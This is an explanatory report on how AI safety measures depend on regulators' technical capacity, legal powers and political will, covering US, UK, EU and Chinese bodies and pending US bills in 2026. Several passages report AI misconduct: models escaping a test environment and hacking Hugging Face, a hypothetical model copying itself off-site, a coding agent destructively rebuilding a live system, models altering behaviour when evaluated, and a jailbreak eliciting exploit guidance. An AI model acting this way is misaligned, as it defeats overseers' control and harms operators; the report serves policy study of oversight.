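# How AI safety measures depend on working regulators and political will

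## What AI safety measures ask of a government

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through deliberate misuse, or because a system pursues aims that its makers never intended. Part of the effort is technical research. Another part consists of laws, public agencies and company rules, and most of these concern a handful of firms known as frontier AI developers: companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. (A model is the trained program itself, the thing that runs behind a chatbot or a software agent.)

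AI safety measures rely on governments because developers have weak incentives to protect everyone else. A company that holds back a risky model loses sales to its rivals and falls behind them, while the safety benefits go to society at large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls this a collective-action problem and concludes that voluntary action by developers will not be enough. Most proposals for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe therefore give a public body a role, and they assume that the state will have the capacity, authority, independence and will to act when a warning about AI arrives.

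### Six measures and the work behind them

In pre-release testing, someone outside the company checks a model for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, before customers get it. In the United States, this is the responsibility of CAISSI, a Commerce Department unit that began as the AI Safety Institute and was called CAISI from 2025 until autumn 2026. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. For testing to lower the risk, testers must get the version the company plans to release, early enough to act on the results. They must test it with its safety filters both on and off, since a thief could remove them. They also need staff, computers and a threshold for unacceptable results, set in advance. Somebody must have the power to delay the release if a model crosses that threshold; otherwise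 the state can only advise the developer. The Trump administration's order on early government access to advanced models, which followed a cybersecurity scare, left that access voluntary, as TechTarget reported in *MIT study warns of major AI risk*.

Incident reporting requires developers, and sometimes their customers, to tell an agency about accidents, misuse and near misses. The agency has to decide what counts as an incident, get people to report things that embarrass them, read the reports, spot patterns that no single company can see, and then warn other companies or order a repair. Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for the US standards agency NIST, notes that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. The slides list open questions, including what should count as an incident, how to get beyond voluntary disclosure and press reports, and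 who should act when an incident occurs.

Under a licensing scheme, a company may not train or sell a model above a certain level of capability until an agency approves it. The agency must write criteria that separate safe models from unsafe ones, and how to do that for frontier models is still partly a research question. It must also judge applications reasonably quickly, inspect licence-holders afterwards, and sometimes refuse a licence. An agency that never refuses is in effect only keeping a register, and applicants have little reason to change a model before they apply.

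An emergency shutdown order requires a company to stop running or training a model within hours or days. The government needs an official on duty who can receive the alarm and sign the order without waiting for a new law. It also needs to know where copies of the model run, including on computers rented from cloud companies, so that the order covers the right machines, and somebody has to confirm that those machines stopped. If hospitals or banks depend on the model, officials will hesitate to sign unless they have a plan for how those users will manage without it. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, an order to the developer stops only the developer's own copies.

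Compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, is easier to measure than the danger a model poses. A compute limit forbids training runs above a set number of calculations, or allows them only on conditions. To enforce one, an agency must know who holds large stocks of advanced chips, check the holders' reports against physical evidence such as chip sales or electricity use, and be able to interrupt a run already under way. It must also keep revising the limit, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. A national limit applies only within that country, so a government that wants it to hold elsewhere needs agreements with other governments and a way to check that they comply.

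Company commitments depend on the state more than they appear to. Frontier developers publish safety policies in which they promise to test for particular dangers, and to add safeguards or stop when a model reaches a stated threshold. Advocates often describe the state as a backstop, which stays out while companies keep their word and steps in if they don't. To fill that role, the state needs an agency that can see enough inside a company to compare its conduct with its promises, and a law that penalizes breaking them. The company must also believe that the agency would detect a breach and that the penalty would follow. Officials also have to notice when a company rewrites a promise so that its conduct still complies.

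### The premise as a chain of steps

Put in order, the premise comes to seven claims:

1. A warning reaches the state.
2. The state understands it.
3. The state has the power to act on it.
4. The state is free to use that power.
5. The state wants to use it.
6. The action binds the firm.
7. The action lasts.

"The state" is shorthand here for inspectors, agency heads, ministers, legislators and judges. They are responsible for different steps, which is one reason why one step can happen without another.

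Suppose engineers at a frontier developer find during an internal test that a new model has copied itself to a server outside the company. This may be a warning shot, an event that reveals a larger future danger while there is still time to prevent it. Political scientists use a broader term, focusing event, for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that can move an issue up the public agenda. If nobody tells the government, even a determined regulator has nothing to act on. If someone does, officials must work out whether the report describes a badly configured server or a model escaping control, and the people best placed to tell them work for the developer. Finding out about the incident and assessing it both require technical capacity, meaning a public body's ability to test AI systems, understand the results and learn of incidents without relying on the developer's word.

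If officials do understand, and conclude that training should stop, they still need legal authority, the power in law to demand information, order changes, stop a model or impose penalties. Without it, they can only ask the company to stop. In the United States, individual states hold some of this authority, but a federal law can displace it, which lawyers call pre-emption. An agency may also leave its authority unused because its head expects to be fired for using it. Independence is a regulator's freedom to reach and publish findings against the wishes of both the industry and the government of the day, and either can undermine it. Regulatory capture occurs when the industry, by its own action, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

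A regulator with power and freedom may still be part of a government with other priorities. Political will requires enough decision-makers to share an understanding of the problem and commit to a remedy they think could work. It depends partly on salience, which is how important voters or officials consider an issue compared with others, and salience can drop quickly. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recalls that the UK's "AI Safety Summit" of November 2023 had become the Paris "AI Action Summit" by early 2025, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, announced that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The report about the escaped model could reach a minister when the salience of AI safety is high or when it is low.

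Two steps remain after the government acts. The sixth is to bind the firm, which means changing what it does. A fine smaller than the profit from carrying on will not do this, and neither will an order the firm can escape by moving the training run abroad. The MIT AI Risk Initiative points out in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* that other industries have both rules and people to enforce them. The seventh step is durability, which means the policy stays in force, with staff and money, after the people who made it leave office. This matters in the invented case because other developers will reach the same ability later, possibly after an election.

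Each of the seven steps is necessary, because the measure stops lowering the risk if any one is missing, even when the other six hold. Their sequence can vary, however. A government that lacks a power but has the will to obtain it can pass a law, though this takes months or years. Officials also need not always act for their power to have an effect, since a developer that expects an order may fix the model first. But a developer expects an order only if it believes that the steps hold, and the effect fades once it learns that one is missing. A developer may also fix the model out of conscience, in which case the risk falls without any public measure having lowered it.

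Proposals seldom spell any of this out, probably in part because the people who design tests and compute thresholds know about models and leave the state to others. A policy paper is also usually written for the government that would have to act, and it would be awkward to open by asking whether that government is competent or willing. Sometimes the premise is built into the wording of a question. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts how dangerous AI would be with precautions in place, they described a scenario in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The question did not cover whether governments would make such efforts. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short on purpose, and they acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies.

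In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how fully 684 US federal documents, some enacted and some only proposed, covered 24 kinds of AI risk between January 2020 and January 2026. One of these risks was governance failure. A document that described an oversight structure earned no credit for this risk unless it also explained how the structure might fail or become ineffective. Governance-related risks came up more often than most. But most documents that mentioned a given risk gave it no more than a few sentences, and for nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that raised it described specific measures in any detail. Hung and colleagues caution that they measured attention only in AI-specific documents, and that general laws may protect people from risks that these documents don't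 address.

Whittlestone is an exception, and treats weak political interest as normal for this work. Advocates can try to raise that interest, look for policies that also serve other goals, or draft regulation now for when interest returns. Political scientists would call that return a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Even then, a government can use the draft only if it has kept the staff and powers to carry it out.

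### Two calculations

All the probabilities in these two examples are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

Five of the seven steps are that the warning arrives and that officials understand it, have the power to act, are free to act and want to act. If each step has an independent probability of 0.8, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so a government that is fairly good at every step would still fail about two times in three. With all seven steps, the chance of success drops to 0.21. Making one of the five steps certain would raise the chance that all five hold only to 0.41. For that chance to reach 0.8, each of the five would need a probability of about 0.956.

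The estimate of 0.33 is probably too low because it assumes that the five steps are independent. A government that cares about AI is also more likely to hire testers and write laws, and if the five steps always held or failed together, the chance would be 0.8. The estimate is therefore not a forecast, but it shows that five conditions can each be likely and still be unlikely to all hold.

The other example is a plan with three backup measures, say testing, incident reporting and shutdown orders. Each works with probability 0.6, and any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster. If they are independent, all three fail with probability 0.4³, or 0.064. But if all three depend on the same government and work exactly when it does, they fail together with probability 0.4. The plan is then about six times as likely to fail, even though each measure is as reliable as before.

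The real situation is presumably somewhere between these two cases. Suppose the government functions with probability 0.8, and no measure works unless it does. If it does, each measure works with probability 0.75, independently of the others. Each measure then still has an overall probability of 0.6 of working. All three fail with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³, or about 0.21. A fourth such measure lowers this to about 0.20, but adding more can never bring it below 0.2, the probability that the government does not function. Reducing the risk further requires a government more likely to function or a measure that works without one. Dependence therefore helps in the first example, where every step has to hold, and hurts in the second, where one success would be enough.

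### Governance failure as a risk in its own right

Saeri and colleagues asked a panel of experts about the risk of governance failure. They defined it as regulation and oversight too weak to keep pace with AI development, leaving society unable to manage the risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 155 rated governance failure, the second-largest group for any of the 24 risks. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for the period to 2030. The top level, catastrophic, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

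Assuming no further AI-specific precautions, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 16.6 percent from competitive dynamics, the race among developers or states, and close to 14 percent from governance failure. In the scenario with pragmatic efforts, every risk stayed at 5 percent or more and five stayed above 10 percent, while governance failure was between 5 and 10 percent. This lower figure is more relevant to whether safety measures depend on working regulators, because the scenario already assumes that governments make an effort. The experts evidently did not think effort guaranteed success, since they still saw a substantial chance of catastrophe from inadequate governance.

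These percentages are experts' beliefs, and they are probably too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. Only 12 panel members worked for governments. The researchers also warn in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the percentages can't be added up because the categories overlap. Governance failure may overlap with the others more than most categories do. One expert, who put the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent, called governance failure a direct cause of other harms, including racing and unsafe deployment, so the panel probably counted some of the same imagined disasters in several categories.

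The panel also rated who is responsible for addressing each risk and who is vulnerable to it, on scales from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) had median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Users of AI and people affected by its decisions scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability, but the affected people scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Saeri and colleagues observe that aviation and nuclear power have the same gap between responsibility and vulnerability, but that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability bridge this gap in those industries, while the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

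They see the two responsible groups, developers and governance actors, as "at risk of weakening together rather than compensating for one another", which bears on the backup example. Competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage, which tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules or to offer self-regulation instead. The ratings are consistent with this interpretation but do not establish it. The panellists disagreed about how exposed public bodies are. One wrote that governance actors are not vulnerable to governance failure, since they are the ones who fail. Another, commenting on competitive dynamics, rated them highly vulnerable because a change in the political climate can redirect an institute such as CAISI.

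Saeri and colleagues asked experts for a single responsibility score that covered three things: whether an actor ought to address a risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and whether harm follows from its choices. An expert who thought governments had a duty to act but lacked the ability could still have rated them highly, so a high score does not mean that the experts thought governments could do the job.

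## Technical capacity: can a regulator see the danger?

A government's ability to oversee frontier AI is easier to check than its duty to do so, because outsiders can count a public body's money, staff and computers. Technical capacity consists of skilled staff, money, computing power, access to the models, and sources of information that the developer does not control. Money can buy staff and computers, but access and independent information are harder to buy because the developer controls the models and holds most of the information about them.

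The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body in London, trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax in May 2026. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when the system refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. AI developers compete for people who can do this work, and the institute has hired former employees of OpenAI and Google.

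Regulators have more trouble getting access to AI models than to most products. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a contrast with the US road-safety agency, whose staff crash cars carrying dummies into walls and publish the results. An agency can buy a car from a dealer, but an unreleased model exists only on computers the developer controls, so testers need either the company's cooperation or a legal right to demand access.

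Independent information matters because some failures appear only after testing. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was given a routine bug-fixing task in December 2025. The agent judged that deleting and rebuilding the live system was the most efficient solution, and doing so caused a 13-hour outage. The agent was working as designed, and a regulator who had tested the model beforehand could easily have missed the problem.

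A public body can have technical capacity without legal power, and vice versa. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but it is a research organisation inside a government department. When asked in October 2025 whether the government planned to give it binding regulatory functions, the minister Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*. On 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office gained the power to demand documents and model access and to fine developers, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). An agency with too few testers may not know which changes to order or whether a company has made them.

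### The main public bodies in 2026

CAISI, the US testing unit, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, took over as acting head. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that a Commerce Department official had described Fall's appointment as an interim arrangement from the outset, and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. On 8 November the unit still had no permanent head, and other staff had left. A director would normally set testing priorities, recruit specialists and negotiate with developers over access, so a long vacancy probably hampers a small unit considerably. Industry opposition doesn't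 fully explain the unit's low funding, since OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. In October the government announced another £120 million for it (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Its American counterpart, CAISSI, has only a small fraction of its yearly budget. Startmag's *This is how the British government tests chatbots to uncover AI threats* exaggerates the gap by comparing £360 million in British funding, which looks like a total over several years, with about $10 million for a single year of American funding.

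The institute's leadership has also changed. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, left that full-time role at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). An interim director ran the institute in mid-2026, and by the end of November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were its directors. Leung stayed on as vice-chair, so unlike CAISSI the institute kept some of its senior expertise.

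In the European Union, the figure of 36 covers only the AI Office's evaluation unit, but that unit is the part that has to judge for itself what a model can do, and it deals with every large developer selling in Europe. National authorities, which handle much of the enforcement for high-risk uses of AI, are also behind. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the European Commission which office would serve as their single contact point. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

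China's capacity is harder to compare. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, list Chinese rules on generative AI services, the labelling of AI-made content, human-like chat services and AI agents. China also has testing expertise. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has its own safety benchmark, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2026. But we can't tell from rules and benchmarks how many people can test a model for the state, or on what terms developers let them in. Language also makes comparison harder. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, left China out of a study of AI oversight because a fair assessment would have required reading its regulations in Chinese.

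All these sums are small compared with what developers can spend. In the same British package, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a new government biosecurity laboratory, which does not supervise them, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is about three times the AI Security Institute's annual funding and more than 25 times CAISSI's. The comparison is rough, because the credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value and may last several years.

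Pay is a related difficulty. An August 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, nearly half of the salary is a special technical allowance, so the government already pays well above its base rate to attract these people. The advertisement asks for someone who can help a small team move "at the speed of billion-dollar AI companies".

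### Learning of incidents from the developer

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act (the member responsible for steering it through Parliament), complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post". According to 高, Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Office could not yet enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models, though it would be able to shortly afterwards, but one of the world's larger regulators still found out about a serious incident at the same time as the public.

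A company that reports its own incident chooses when to report it and which details to include. Even an honest company may leave out logs an investigator would want, or describe something as a testing error when an outside expert would consider it more serious. The regulator can't easily tell, because it has nothing to compare the account with.

The AI Office has opened three channels that could reduce this dependence. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach, companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer, and people who work with a developer can report wrongdoing confidentially. The first two rely on outsiders noticing a problem. Confidential reports can reveal facts that only insiders know, but an employee must first recognise a danger and accept the personal risk of reporting it.

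British politicians have faced the same difficulty. At a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, the MP Liam Byrne told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the redactions, such as security, but readers of the published version cannot judge that. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham wanted developers to report incidents rapidly and independent experts to check their risk management, possibly from inside the laboratories. An embedded expert could learn of a failed test before the company decided how to announce it. But without agreed rights of access, the company would control which tests the expert saw.

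Bollinger and colleagues looked for evidence that is not under developers' control. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, open-source investigation and AI safety, and identified 12 kinds of trace that an AI system operating outside human control might leave. Conversations that users post publicly are one of the most practical kinds. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already used them to document hundreds of real-world incidents. Network traffic is another. The most capable agents do their reasoning through a few cloud providers, so unexpected traffic to those providers could reveal an agent running where nobody had authorised it.

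Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open-source methods cannot by themselves detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold much of the most useful evidence, such as records of a model's internal activity. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's computers also leaves fewer traces outside them. The researchers rated detecting unexpected connections or self-copying as difficult, but highly feasible for a regulator with access to the providers' data. They had not tested their methods on a confirmed case of loss of control because they knew of none when they published in June. For now, open-source evidence is more likely to help an agency decide what to ask a developer than to provide the answers.

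### How 24 countries compare

Qiao and colleagues assessed state capacity more broadly in a study for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. They used public information up to 31 August 2026 to grade 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas: institutions, technical evaluation, verification of compliance, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. Each indicator had five grades, and the top two meant that a country had "relatively stable arrangements".

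Countries did best on institutions. About two-thirds had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws and for coordination between agencies. The results for technical work were weaker:

| Capability | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
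| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | About a quarter |
| Limiting risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

Roughly two-thirds of the countries also had stable arrangements for monitoring signs of risk, but only about a quarter had them for incident reporting. Many governments therefore probably monitor risk without a reliable way to learn about incidents from the companies involved. They can follow the news, research papers and public incident databases, but they are likely to miss whatever developers don't disclose.

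High-income countries were better prepared overall, though Qiao and colleagues found that income did not fully explain the differences. They warn against reading the results as a ranking. The study is also a limited measure of capacity, because a country that publishes a great deal may look better prepared than one whose security services test models in secret, and a government may have formal arrangements but too few people to run them. Several AI developers contributed to the report, including Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. For catastrophic risk, average preparedness matters less than the capacity of the few states where the leading developers are based, since a well-prepared government elsewhere may have little influence over how those companies train their models.

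### Small teams, outside evaluators and AI tools

A regulator may need far fewer resources than a developer, because it only has to find out whether a frontier model is dangerous, not build one. A small expert team with good access might manage that. The British institute is the best evidence for this view. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for testing. It published results six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely, according to Startmag.

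The institute's warnings can also reach the prime minister. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that they were highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to the parliamentary committee the next day. According to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. A body with a little over 100 technical staff had therefore assessed a danger and got the prime minister to repeat its warning in public. But developers had also been telling Burnham that intervention was needed, so the letter was not the government's only source of concern.

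Both examples depend on conditions that other countries may lack. The institute has far more money than CAISSI, and it relies on collaboration with the companies for early access to models. Six days was enough to publish useful findings about Mythos's cyber abilities, but other dangers may take longer to assess, especially if they appear only when a model works for weeks or interacts with other systems.

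Rost argues that even complete access may not be enough. Some recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so a regulator with the model's internal parameters and training records still can't be sure how it would behave outside the evaluation. Rost compared six oversight arrangements, from those for criminal sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Trade secrecy is the main obstacle to overseeing the sentencing software, and forcing the company to disclose its method would largely remove it. Disclosure helps less with frontier models because the overseer may not be able to interpret what the company discloses.

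The US Food and Drug Administration did well in the same comparison. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and Rost rated its accountability arrangements as strong. Most of these devices do one narrow job that reviewers can still assess, so the agency's success shows that a state can build technical capacity, but not that it can do so for general-purpose models. Rost assigned the ratings alone, and acknowledges that frontier oversight may look weak partly because its institutions are poorly designed and not because the models are too capable. Better funding and design would help in that case, but would help less if the models' capability is the main obstacle.

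Outside evaluators could fill some of the gaps. Universities, charities and specialist companies can hire people whom a government cannot, and several teams are more likely than one to notice a mistake. The UK institute already has more than £15 million in grants for outside research. But outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and the redactions Byrne complained about suggest that a company can also influence what they publish. They also need funding. Bollinger and colleagues considered sustained funding from outside the industry the most valuable structural step towards independent monitoring, and suggested that philanthropists could pay for it at first. That would reduce reliance on government budgets, but an authority would still have to act on what the evaluators found.

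AI may also make a small regulator more productive, and it may well be the cheapest way for a unit of 36 people to keep up. Hung and colleagues used a language model to score federal documents much faster than human readers could have, and similar tools could help an agency read incident reports or run thousands of tests. The British government is already spending £70 million on a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

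Developers gain from the same tools, however, and have their newest models before any regulator does. In its letter to Burnham, the institute noted evidence that companies using AI to build their next models were speeding up development, so a regulator could become much faster and still fall behind. An agency that uses a frontier model for oversight also depends on one of the companies it oversees, and has to trust the kind of system it is trying to evaluate. It could avoid part of this dependence by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The UK institute has studied how far the best of these lag behind the frontier in cyber skills, and that lag limits how much they can help a regulator test the newest systems.

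## What the law lets governments do

A regulator that has tested a model and found it dangerous still needs legal authority to respond. The table ranks six legal powers by how little choice each leaves the developer.

| Power | What officials can do | Who holds it over frontier models on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ask for access or information, which the developer may refuse | US federal agencies, under an order of June 2026; the UK's AI Security Institute |
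| Compel information | Demand documents or reports | European Commission (AI Act, Article 91); California (SB 53) |
| Test | Demand access to a model and examine it | European Commission (Article 92) |
| Order a correction | Make the developer add safeguards or obey a rule | European Commission (Article 93) |
| Block or withdraw | Keep a model off the market, or take it off | European Commission (Article 93); US Commerce Department, for foreign access only |
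| Punish | Fine or prosecute | European Commission (Article 101); California's attorney general; US authorities, for breaches of export controls |

A government can have a stronger power without the weaker ones. California can punish a developer that hides an incident, but SB 53 gives officials no right to test or stop a model. General laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection also apply to AI companies, though mostly after someone has been harmed.

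### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can compel information and has every power ranked above that in the table. It could not use these powers against developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, when Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels "the world's top AI regulator".

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the technical documents that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they comply. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents don't show whether the developer complies, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. A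 scientific panel that advises the Office can prompt an investigation by issuing a formal alert.

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to meet its legal duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Office may first hold talks with the developer, and if the developer offers suitable safeguards, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

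The Act calls these measures requests, but Article 101 makes it an offence to ignore them, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), a developer can also be fined for refusing an information request, whatever its model is like, and the rules apply wherever the company has its headquarters. Officials who depend on a developer for evidence can therefore punish it for withholding that evidence without first proving that its model is dangerous.

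The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model applies to the European market. It has little power over a developer that trains a model in California and uses it only inside the company, even though a model may be most dangerous before release. Articles 91 to 93 also set no fast track for emergencies, and an evaluation takes time, especially for a unit as small as the AI Office's.

### What Washington can ask for and what it can order

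No US federal statute gives an agency power over frontier models specifically. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. The order also asks them to help choose "trusted partners" who would get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). These requests are voluntary, so a developer may decline to share a model, share it for a week, or release it after the government has objected. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Its binding parts apply to federal agencies, which must, for example, set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

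In the same month, however, the Commerce Department used a power that Congress had created for other purposes to take two models offline. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 that got the model to identify security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which it can use to notify a single company that a particular product now needs an export licence. The letter covered Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Mills describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

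The restriction covered only foreign nationals. But Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later in June, and the models became available again.

The episode shows that a determined administration can act within days and without a new law. It is weaker evidence that the United States has the power to shut down a model. A company able to verify nationality could have kept serving its American customers, and an export rule is poorly suited to a model that endangers people from inside its developer's own data centre.

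### State laws and the order against them

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to publish a report on each new frontier model at release. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers largely choose what goes in their frameworks, so the state mostly enforces commitments that the companies wrote themselves.

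New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These measures mainly help a state find out about a danger.

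Trump had already moved against state AI laws in an executive order of 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, and pre-emption normally requires an act of Congress or an agency rule authorised by such an act, so the order works indirectly. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers onerous. States with such laws risk losing some federal broadband money. The order also directed two federal commissions to consider national rules or policies that could override state ones, and White House advisers to draft a pre-emption law for Congress. Until a court or Congress acts, developers still have to obey SB 53, but other states may hesitate to pass laws that could get them sued or lose them a grant.

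### The bills before Congress

Several proposals would give the federal government the powers it lacks, but none had become law by 6 December 2026. They differ most in who could stop a model and what that person would have to show.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The House sent it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that meet federal minimum requirements, undergo yearly audits and report critical incidents. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" with continuing access to their unredacted records. If this verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter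 to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. This power would be broader than the European Commission's because it would cover models that have not been released to customers.

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill. It would require developers of the most powerful models to build in a way to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered, so later rules would largely determine when the government could order a shutdown.

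In November Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks. It would also include "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still taking advice on the text.

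A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, and would bar them from releasing an advanced model unless they did. The government could keep a model off the market by showing that its developer had not cooperated, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

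Anthropic's draft bill, which the company circulated privately in Congress before Politico published it in October, would let the government block a model only under much narrower conditions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results.

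| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk"; a preliminary determination is enough for up to 45 days |
| Lieu–Moran | Department of Homeland Security | An emergency such as loss of control |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal government | A serious and immediate danger |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Department of Energy's programme, by barring release | That the developer had not taken part in testing |
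| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage |

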